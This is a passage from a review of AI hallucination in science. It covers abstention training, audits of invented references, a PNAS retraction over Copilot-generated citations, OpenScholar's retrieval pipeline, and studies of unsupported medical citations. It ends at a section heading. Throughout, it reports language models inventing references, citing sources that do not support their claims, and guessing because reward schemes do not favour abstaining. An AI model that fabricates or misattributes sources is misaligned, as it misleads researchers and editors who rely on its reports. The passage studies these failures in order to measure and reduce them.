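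Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the older questions correctly and scored 43, which means about 24% of its answers were wrong and 9% were partial or missing. The share of errors halved while the share without a full answer stayed the same, so the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge rather than more abstention. Under a stricter rule with t = 0.9, the same answers from Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29.

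The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. For Fable 5.2 this is more than half. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, so when they do not answer correctly, they nearly always decline or give a partial answer. A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model is accurate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Scientists choosing a model should therefore look at its accuracy as well.

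### Training a model to stay within its knowledge

Developers can also try to directly train models to abstain. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used *FAITH*, a method published in April, to try to train two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer the questions they knew and refuse the others.

They sampled six answers to every training question and counted the question as known if at least one was right. They also measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and used both results to sort the questions into four "knowledge states", which they described to the model in words instead of numbers. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward was one point for a correct answer plus between −2 and +2 points for the question's knowledge state. In use, one model predicts the knowledge state, the trained model answers, and another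 model can revise the answer after reading three Wikipedia passages.

Dong and colleagues report two measures. Precision is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness counts the known questions it answers correctly and the unknown ones it refuses, as a share of all questions. The results on SciQ, a set of science questions, were:

| Method on SciQ | Llama3-8B: precision | Llama3-8B: truthfulness | Mistral-7B: precision | Mistral-7B: truthfulness |
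|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.2% | 45.4% | 65.9% | 42.5% |
| UAlign, which uses numerical uncertainty scores | 76.4% | 48.0% | 73.2% | 46.7% |
| FAITH | 80.6% | 50.0% | 81.4% | 51.4% |

FAITH improves on both methods, but probably not by teaching the models to abstain. Truthfulness equals precision times the share of known questions, plus the share of all questions that the model correctly refuses. In five versions of FAITH without the Wikipedia step, across both models, truthfulness on SciQ is the same multiple of precision, 0.619. That ratio should have varied if correct refusals had contributed much. The reward may explain why they didn't, because it gives the same points for the knowledge state whatever the model replies. A refusal therefore earns no more than a wrong guess, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

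On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, 87% of the Wikipedia step's revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one. But on SciQ the step corrected no more answers than it made wrong, and Mistral's precision was higher without it, at 83.7%. Adding retrieval to a model can therefore make its scientific answers worse.

### Objections to the scoring account

OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer anyone can find. When a search fails, a test based on accuracy still rewards a guess. Some people nevertheless expect hallucinations to disappear as models become more accurate and learn to search, and the fall in Fable's errors gives this view some support.

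Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, using a simple counterexample: a system that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not much use to a researcher. Their theorem implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ, and so be poorly calibrated. Calibration here means how closely a model's probabilities match the training text, so a model can decline questions and still report its confidence accurately.

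Tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these few tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing, so the main benchmarks have to change. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. They show that guessing raises scores and that a useful remedy for hallucination lowers them. They did not train two models that differed only in how developers scored them, so we don't know how many hallucinations the scoring causes.

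The proposed rule also depends on a stated confidence threshold, which Kalai and colleagues concede users rarely give when they ask a question. It treats all errors alike, so it would penalise an answer of 7 mmHg as heavily as one of 16 mmHg when the right figure is 6. Long answers are a particular problem. If a summary contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 36%. At t = 0.5, a model that treats any false claim as an error should therefore refuse to write the summary, although most scientists would want it.

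The rule also does not prevent confident errors. A model that learned only the 2021 result for velorastat may be 95% sure of 9 mmHg and would give that figure even at t = 0.9. Better scoring would therefore do little to improve time sensitivity.

### Hypotheses and the cost of abstention

A test cannot mark a new hypothesis right or wrong when a model proposes it, because the answer is not yet settled. *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on later discoveries. Its benchmark, TruthHypo, contains 2,024 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene. The model has to predict whether one increases the other, decreases it or has no relation to it. The real relations come from papers published from 2024 onwards, and the models had learned only from earlier material.

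GPT-4o was right 61.8% of the time on its own, 60.8% when it received older papers, and 67.0% when it received both the papers and a database of known relations. Adding both reduced the accuracy of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B from 43.2% to 39.6%, which is below the 41% that would come from always choosing the most common answer for each type of pair. The test's "no relation" answers are less certain than the others because they mean only that the database contains no direct relation, so a model that proposes one may turn out to be right.

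Xiong and colleagues also built KnowHD, a checker that splits the reasoning behind a hypothesis into separate claims and calculates the share supported by older papers and known relations. For chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 61.0% overall and 72.8% among the hypotheses with more than 80% support. In a second study, two experts compared 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses and chose the better-supported one as more likely to be true 59% of the time, only slightly better than chance. The experts were judging plausibility, because nobody had tested the hypotheses.

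TruthHypo doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, so it forces the kind of guess that Kalai and colleagues want to discourage. This is reasonable for hypotheses, because a hypothesis labelled as one is not a hallucination, even if it turns out to be false. The reasoning offered in its support can still contain hallucinations, which KnowHD is meant to detect.

Abstention reduces errors, but it also reduces coverage, the share of questions a model answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro avoided 19 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost 10 right ones. The loss is likely to be greatest at the research frontier, where few papers exist and a model has little reason to be confident. A model with a high confidence threshold would answer textbook questions but decline many of the questions specialists most want to ask. Filtering hypotheses by their support in older papers has a similar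 drawback, because the most original ideas may have the least support.

The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm an error does compared with the benefit of a right answer. With t = 0.9, a model should withhold even the KnowHD-filtered hypotheses, which were right 72.8% of the time. Such a high threshold would be sensible for a drug dose, where one error can do great harm. But if one true hypothesis is worth nine failed experiments, the penalty for an error is 1/9 of a point and the threshold is 0.1, so a laboratory should want to see any hypothesis with more than a 10% chance of being right.

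## Attribution: references to papers that do not exist

A database search can usually show whether a paper exists, so references can be used to measure how much invented material gets past authors, reviewers and editors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They estimate that four large collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

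### How the audit searches for each paper

Three of the collections hold preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the researchers took a random 10% of those from 2020 onwards. A reference goes through up to five steps:

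1. Software extracts the reference and identifies its title.
2. It looks for the title in an index built from two databases of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A close match is enough, so small spelling mistakes don't matter. This step matches 95.1% of references.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes entries that are probably not academic works. This leaves 2.33% unmatched.
4. The researchers correct titles that the software extracted badly and search again, which leaves 1.54%.
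5. They look for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. They accept a reference if Google Scholar has a clear record of the work, or if several papers cite a work with the same title.

References that fail all five steps count as "unmatched". The test covers only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The language model in step 3 checks whether an entry looks academic, not whether the paper exists.

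### Counting the excess over the baseline

An unmatched reference may be to a real work that the databases lack or whose title was garbled by a formatting fault. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable in all four collections until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues treat this earlier share as their method's ordinary error rate and attribute only the rise above it to language models.

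Suppose that a collection received 100,000 references in one month of 2022, and 300 of them, or 0.3%, were unmatched. In the same month of 2025 it received 200,000, and 1,000 were unmatched. At the 2022 rate, 600 would have been unmatched, so the estimate is 400 invented references, or 0.2% of the total. Labelling all 1,000 as invented would be wrong for about 600 of them, and we can't tell from this calculation which 400 were invented.

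The estimate depends on the ordinary error rate staying at 0.3%. If it had risen to 0.4%, perhaps because authors had started to cite more obscure reports, only 200 of the references would be invented. Zhao and colleagues use a regression instead of subtraction, but make the same assumption. There is reasonable evidence for it. The collections cover different fields and supply their references in different formats, yet the unmatched share rose sharply in all of them. Within arXiv, the share rose more in subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing (correlation 0.44).

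### How common invented references are

The estimates for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Share of references invented | Roughly one in | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

The number for PubMed Central must refer to the whole archive, because the 10% sample has only about 280,000 references a month. The figure of 146,932 for the year is based on the assumption that the trends up to August continued until December.

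The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other collections show the same pattern, although the share with at least half unmatched also rose by 2 points on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models give authors a mixture of real and invented references, and that authors accept some of them without checking. It is hard for a reviewer to notice one invented title among 40 real ones.

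### Who cites them and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and period, and adjusted for ordinary matching errors. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors in the comparison group. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. It had largely closed by 2025 because the authors who cited invented work had increased their output much faster. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large teams.

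Newcomers know the literature less well, so they may be less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. They may also use language models more. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

An invented reference also gives credit for work that nobody did. On arXiv, the names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing author. When they did match, the authors had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the authors in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

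The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues infer that models redistribute far more credit through real references than through invented ones. This is plausible, but they matched these papers by date, field and length of reference list, not by the authors' experience, and newcomers may cite prominent authors more often even without using a model.

Researchers rarely learn that someone has cited them for a paper they never wrote. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception, in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation involving her work.

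### How many get past moderators and journals

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, though not specifically for false references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were inventions, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv ended up on the site.

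Peer review removed few of the invented references in biology preprints. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This figure may overstate the failure, because some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and a journal has no reason to remove those. Rates of invented references were markedly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no steady trend in between.

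The databases are also becoming less reliable as a check. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries are for publications that do not exist. If several papers copy the same invented reference, it will pass step 5 of the audit as real.

The audit cannot establish why a reference in any single paper is unmatched. The cause may be a chatbot, a formatting error, a gap in the databases or a paper mill, which is a business that sells manuscripts. The audit also does not measure how important the reference was to the argument, or test whether real papers support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider citations that fail to support their claims a more common problem.

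### The *Lancet* audit and its units

Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University, began a similar audit after an AI tool inserted an invented source into something he was writing (Fortune, 2026). He said in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references, but that a journal editor found the fake reference.

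*Fabricated citations*, a letter by Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, reports an audit of 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the method. Software used the identifier attached to each reference to fetch a paper, then compared its details with those in the reference. If they didn't match, and the reference was still suspect after several filters, the software searched four databases for the cited title. It labelled the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

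The letter's main rate, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference was lower, at one in 277 (36 per 10,000), because some papers had several. The two figures are easy to confuse. For example, *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) gives 57 per 10,000 as the share of papers affected.

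Counting fabricated references per paper also affects the comparison between article types. Review articles had 16.7 per 10,000 papers and other types had 10.6, but Topaz points out that reviews have longer reference lists. If reviews cite 57% more papers than other articles do, their references are no more likely to be fabricated.

We can compare the two audits by the share of references that are fake. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, or some 393,000 per 10,000 papers. They found 56.9 fakes per 10,000 papers, which is 0.014% of references, or one in 6,900. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is nearly twenty times higher.

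Much of the difference probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues excluded. HealthDay (2026) reports that they checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, a number PubMed gives each paper it indexes, and left out the other 23%. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include a reference to it only if that reference carried another paper's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* argues that the most blatant fakes are among the excluded references. The reader found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references that list both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors.

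According to Practical Neurology, the audit's validation also measured precision (the share of flagged references that were really fake) but not recall (the share of fake references that the audit found). The *Lancet* figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is the better guide to the scale of the problem, if their baseline is right.

In both audits, the sharpest increase came in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues link this to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, but preprints don't have that delay, and their rates of nonexistent references rose at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise came with AI search and research assistants, which supply citations automatically.

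### Why a small false-alarm rate matters

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the team's hardest technical problem. The final system had a precision of 91%, so about 3,682 of its 4,046 flagged references were fake and 364 were not. The table shows what would happen if a checker found all 3,682 fakes but raised false alarms at different rates.

| False alarms per reference checked | False alarms in 97.1 million | Share of flags that are really fake |
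|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 971,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97,100 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,710 | 27% |
| 1 in 267,000 | 364 | 91% |

If a checker wrongly flagged just one real reference in 1,000, 96% of flagged authors would be innocent. Real references also often contain mistakes, and CIDRAP quotes an estimate that about one in four references in medical journals has an error. If that rate holds here, the audit had to distinguish a few thousand fakes from some 24 million references with a wrong page number, a shortened title or a similar error.

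Zhao and colleagues can tolerate many more false alarms than a journal editor can, because they subtract the usual number of them from the total. An editor is judging one author's reference list and cannot make that correction.

Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about its methods. The team validated its system on 500 records. With fakes this rare, a modest error in the estimated precision would not change the upward trend, but it would matter to anyone using the system to accuse individuals.

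### A retraction over formatting

On 6 July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary about immune tissue around the ageing brain, which it had published nine months earlier. According to 李 and 梅, the editors had noticed references they could not verify. Most of the commentary's dozen or more references matched nothing in public databases. The authors, at Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, explained that they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. *PNAS* also objected to a figure the authors had made with generative AI, against its rules.

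On this account, Copilot had the seemingly clerical task of working from a PubMed identifier, not finding or recommending a paper. The identifier is an arbitrary number that contains no clue to the paper's title. Ordinary software looks it up and copies the record. A language model that doesn't look it up has to generate a likely title, just as a model that has never seen a person's birthday has to guess the date. Copilot probably generated the title this way.

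Some commenters on Retraction Watch argue that an invented reference proves the authors never read the work they cited. The *PNAS* case is a counterexample if the authors' explanation is true, because they started with identifiers of real papers. In this case and Topaz's, the error arose while a model was tidying a text. Scientists should therefore leave formatting to software that looks up each record, and check the references again after a model's last edit.

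### What journals and arXiv do now

Several leading journals have begun to check references automatically. 李 and 梅 report that *Science*, *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* told the news site STAT that they use tools for this, and *Science* said it had found no fake references in its published papers. Other publishers had done less by May 2026. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was exploring options for screening. Taylor & Francis returns suspect manuscripts to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of problematic references.

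Publishers have done little about fake citations in papers already in print. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction, retraction or other action, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

Editors also disagree about the right penalty. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of *JAMA* journals, want a retraction whenever a paper contains an invented reference. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on invented references, such as one in which 18 of 30 were invented, and issue corrections for the rest. His approach fits the evidence better, as 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. But it requires an editor to judge what each reference contributes, whereas Bauchner and Rivara's rule is simple and gives authors a stronger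 reason to check their references.

Conferences face the same problem. According to Zhao and colleagues, the AI-detection company GPTZero reported 100 hallucinations in papers accepted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

arXiv has chosen a harsh penalty for clear cases. Since May 2026 it has banned authors for a year if a submission shows obvious signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot instructions, as The Next Web reports. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said that every author is responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it, in a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026). A detection algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can file complaints. CERN Courier adds that some suspended authors must afterwards submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv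 lifts all restrictions.

Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues' figures support that doubt. If each affected paper had two invented references, the 3,353 invented references on arXiv in August 2025 would come from nearly 1,700 papers. arXiv also needs near-certainty about each paper, which an estimate of the excess cannot provide. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's moderators were already struggling with submissions that had doubled in two years, and that arXiv began to limit submissions in October.

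Checking that references exist is still worthwhile because it is easy and, when it works, completely removes one kind of hallucination. It does little for the other properties. For example, a citation to the 2021 velorastat paper with the uncorrected figure would pass, since that paper exists. Search tools that retrieve real papers and verify the citations with code prevent most invented references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from such tools and found that the tools almost never invent one, though they can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

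## Retrieval: literature answers built from real papers

The OpenScholar system answers questions about the scientific literature by first fetching passages from real papers. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several other institutions built it. Anyone can download the model, the index and the data, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested the same language models with and without retrieval. *Nature* published the final version of the paper in February 2026.

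### How OpenScholar builds an answer

Suppose that a scientist asks how well velorastat lowers blood pressure. The work starts before the question arrives:

1. The developers split 45 million open-access papers into blocks of 250 words and attach the paper's title to each block, which gives about 234 million passages. A small model converts every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
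2. The system converts the question in the same way and takes the 100 passages whose numbers are closest to it. It also searches the database Semantic Scholar, using keywords that a language model writes, and runs a web search limited to academic sites.
3. A second model, the reranker, reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The system also takes citation counts into account, allows at most three passages per paper, and keeps the best ten.
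4. The language model writes a draft from these passages and cites them by number.
5. The same model writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it leaves out side effects, and revises the draft after each one. A comment can start another search.
6. The model checks that the retrieved passages support every statement that needs a citation, and adds citations where they are missing.

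The model cites passages by number and never has to generate a paper's title, so the system hardly ever invents a reference.

Asai and colleagues ran these steps with GPT-4o and with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained on answers from the same process. The revisions in step 5 do not always help. When they prepared the training data, a model that compared first drafts with final answers chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because the revisions had overedited the text or made it repetitive.

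### When a citation counts as correct

Two measures show how well an answer's citations work. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that get it from the passages they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their statement. Take a four-sentence answer about velorastat:

| Sentence | Sources cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor and colleagues gave 412 adults velorastat or a placebo. | 2021 paper | Yes |
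| Velorastat lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo. | 2024 correction, a study in rats | The correction does; the rat study adds nothing |
| It also prevented strokes. | 2021 paper | No, the trial did not count strokes |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks. | 2021 paper | Yes |

Three of the four sentences have support, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations are useful, so precision is 60%. Researchers often combine the two in a single score called F1:

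F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 67%

Deleting the citation after the stroke sentence would raise precision to 75%, but the unsupported claim would remain. A false sentence can also score well if its source contains the same error, as it can under Rashkin and colleagues' test of support.

### Results on ScholarQABench

To test the system, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, which has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. It also includes three older sets of questions about single papers. Most of the new questions have no reference answer, so for those the benchmark scores only the citations.

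For 100 computer science questions, experts also listed the points that a good answer should contain, 4.4 per question on average. These points make up 60% of the "correctness" score, and general qualities such as length, expertise and use of citations make up the rest. A language model does the marking. The score is therefore a grade for the whole answer, not the percentage of statements that are true. The results on those 100 questions were:

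| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 | $0.006 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | $0.01 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | $0.05 |
| OpenScholar with the 8B model | 51.1 | 47.9 | $0.003 |
| PaperQA2, another literature system | 45.6 | 48.0 | $0.30–2.30 |

The *Nature* version reports that OpenScholar leads GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5%, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. These figures match the differences in the table for the 8B model, so they are percentage points. PaperQA2's citations were slightly better than OpenScholar's, even though Asai and colleagues had to run it without the paywalled papers it can normally use.

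Giving GPT-4o the passages accounted for more than half of its gain in correctness. Among the later steps, reranking mattered most. Without it, the citation F1 of OpenScholar with GPT-4o fell from 39.5 to 22.9. Removing either self-feedback or the citation check lowered it to about 31. For the 8B model, removing self-feedback slightly improved the citations. Llama 3.1 8B without the extra training got worse when given more than ten passages, and its citation F1 fell to as low as 10.

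Retrieval also lowered GPT-4o's score on QASA, a set of detailed questions about single computer science papers. The overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 21.2 to 18.3.

The largest effect was on invented references. On computer science questions, GPT-4o without retrieval listed an average of 5.7 papers per answer, and 79% of them did not exist. In biomedicine the share was 95%. OpenScholar with the 8B model invented none. GPT-4o's rates are far higher than those Zhao and colleagues found in preprints and published papers, where authors have had a chance to check the references.

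Most of the real papers that the models cited without retrieval did not support the claims either. However, the evaluators read only these papers' abstracts, so they may have missed support in the full text. The citation scores can also be too strict for every system, because a sentence without its own citation may be supported by a citation in the sentence next to it.

### What the experts preferred

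Asai and colleagues asked PhD students and postdocs to answer 108 questions, which took about 56 minutes each. Sixteen experts compared these answers with those from the models. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answers in 70% of comparisons and OpenScholar's 8B version in 51%. They preferred GPT-4o without retrieval in only 32%.

OpenScholar's answers were longer than the experts'. In the published paper, its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. To test whether length explained the preference, the researchers shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to an average of 333 words. The experts rated these at least as good as the human answers in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length alone doesn't explain the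 preference.

These preferences are weak evidence of whether the citations were sound. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, and the researchers measured citation accuracy separately. In a sample of 59 written explanations, experts gave coverage as a reason for their choice in 29% and mentioned citations in only 9%. The researchers themselves warn that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature (Nature Asia, 2026).

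### Medical sources that do not support the answer

General chatbots with web search have a similar problem. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their tool, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements, downloads the sources, and has a language model judge whether each source supports each statement. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that no source supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

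The automatic judge is reasonably good. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, had three doctors assess 284 pairs of statements and sources. The judge agreed with the majority of doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. The test is lenient, because a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it. A reader who opens only the link beside a statement would find support less often.

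The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that some answers contain several unsupported statements while many contain none. In a sample from the earlier version, answers averaged between four and five statements. If each of five statements had an independent 70% chance of support, only 17% of answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but the actual share was just over half.

Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce found similar rates when they put 303 questions to AI search tools. In search modes, the cited sources failed to support between a quarter and nearly half of the claims, according to Earth.com's *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*. In one "deep research" tool, which writes long reports, 97.5% of claims were unsupported, so longer searches don't necessarily improve support. An unsupported claim can still be true, since the model may have learned the fact in training,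 but the reader can't confirm it from the cited page.

### Real identifiers attached to the wrong papers

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a preprint that Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises. Three models wrote 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on, and the researchers checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. With about 30 references, a typical review would contain three to nine faulty ones.

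Only 0.6% of the errors were invented papers. In 77% of the errors, the reference had a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article. A wrong identifier does not show that a real paper was cited for claims it never made, which is how Yesil Science describes these errors. The title could still be right, and the paper could support the claim. Software that looks up each identifier and compares the titles should catch most of these errors.

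Shin and colleagues tested a checker that has a language model verify each reference in several steps. Of 270 references that experts had assessed, 62 were faulty. The checker found 60 of these and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. At these rates, it would find about 111 of the 115 faulty references among 1,000 from GPT-5.5 and wrongly flag about 13 good ones. Such a checker suits drafts better than published papers, where faulty references are much rarer.

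In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi and colleagues found that six medical research systems hallucinated between 2.9% and 36.8% of their citations. A step that checked and replaced references raised the best system's score for citation integrity from 40.0 to 90.9. But a review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, points out that the step only checked that the new references existed, not that they were relevant. Replacing an invented reference with a real but irrelevant one could make the error harder to notice.

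### A citation that supports a claim but did not produce it

A citation can support a statement even if the model did not use that source to write it. In OpenScholar's last step, for example, the model may add a citation to a sentence it has already written, and that sentence may have come from its training data or from another passage. The same can happen with citations in the first draft, since the model can draw on both the passages and its training while it writes.

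One way to test whether a model used a retrieved passage is to change the passage and run the system again. If the figure in the retrieved correction is changed from 6 mmHg to 7 and the model still answers 6, it probably took the figure from somewhere else. Citation precision and recall cannot detect this, because they compare only the finished sentence with the source.

A supporting citation is enough for a scientist who wants to check one claim, but where the answer came from matters more when the evidence changes. If a model learned a finding in training, removing the discredited paper from the store may not remove the finding from its answers. Adding citations afterwards also favours agreement, because the system looks for a passage that supports the sentence, not one that contradicts it. It can often find a supporting passage among 45 million papers, even if the better studies disagree.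 People who write from memory and then look for a reference take the same risk.

### When memory and a document disagree

A retrieved document can be wrong, so the model has to choose between the document and what it learned in training. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the ability to choose well "situated faithfulness". They gave models each question twice, once with a correct document and once with a wrong one, and averaged the two accuracies.

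Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers from memory, and half the documents it is given are wrong. If it copies every document, it scores 100% with correct documents and 0% with wrong ones, or 50% overall. If it ignores the documents, it scores 70%. The best possible score is 85%, because when the document is wrong, the model still misses the 30% of questions it can't answer from memory.

The example makes retrieval look worse than it usually is, because half its documents are wrong. If 90% were correct, copying them would give 90% accuracy, and the model would be more accurate relying on them than on its own memory.

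GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B all relied too heavily on the documents they were given. Huang and colleagues warned the model that a document might be wrong and had it weigh the document against its own knowledge. This raised accuracy by up to 24.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.8 for GPT-4o mini, compared with only adding the document to the question. Llama-3-8B did better with fixed rules, such as using its own answer whenever its confidence was above a threshold. Extra training in comparing documents with its own knowledge also improved its results by 8.9 points on average.

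These models are now old, but as the FAITH experiments showed, retrieved passages could still spoil a small model's answers in 2026.

In research, retrieved documents are often newer than the model's training data. If a model learned the figure of 9 mmHg for velorastat and the software retrieves the correction, training the model to rely more on what it learned would make the answer worse. The dates of the two papers, and the fact that one corrects the other, are better evidence of which figure is right than the model's confidence.

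### What retrieval does for the other properties

Retrieval makes verification easier because an answer can link to a specific 250-word passage. If it cites only the whole paper, the reader may need a long search to find the evidence.

There is little evidence on how retrieval affects uncertainty. Huang and colleagues report that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers follow different patterns when it has a document and when it relies on memory. A score of 0.9 may be ordinary in one setting and unusually high in the other, so they suggest comparing each score with others from the same setting. Developers who add retrieval to a model may therefore need to change a threshold they set without it. The finding does not show whether retrieval improves or worsens calibration, and ScholarQABench does not measure confidence.

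Retrieval can help with contextualisation by bringing in more studies. The experts rated OpenScholar with GPT-4o at 4.38 out of 5 for coverage, compared with 4.06 for GPT-4o alone. But the passage that reports a trial's result may not mention the participants' ages, which may be in another block. For paywalled papers, the system usually has only the abstract.

Retrieval also does not judge a study's quality. OpenScholar ranks passages by relevance and citation count, and a weak trial can score highly on both. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on the study's design, age, population and institutional authority. Web search raises the same concern. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims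 about subjects prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

Retrieval helps with time sensitivity, but the store is only as current as its last update. In the tests, the store ended in January 2023, and the system depended on its live searches for anything later. The Semantic Scholar search takes the ten most cited papers for each set of keywords, so it is less likely to return a recent correction, which has had little time to be cited. The experts noticed that some suggested papers were outdated. Retrieval can also return a retracted paper if the store doesn't mark it as retracted.

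ScholarQABench does not test whether OpenScholar gives the same answer twice. The answers may vary because the model generates text at a temperature of 0.7 and the web search can return different papers as its index changes. Two scientists who ask the same question a month apart may therefore get answers based on different evidence.

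## Consistency: asking ten models for references, three times each

A model that invents a reference may well invent a different one when asked again, whereas a real paper it learned in training should keep coming up. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested whether this difference can separate real references from invented ones, using ten models without retrieval.

### What the models had to do

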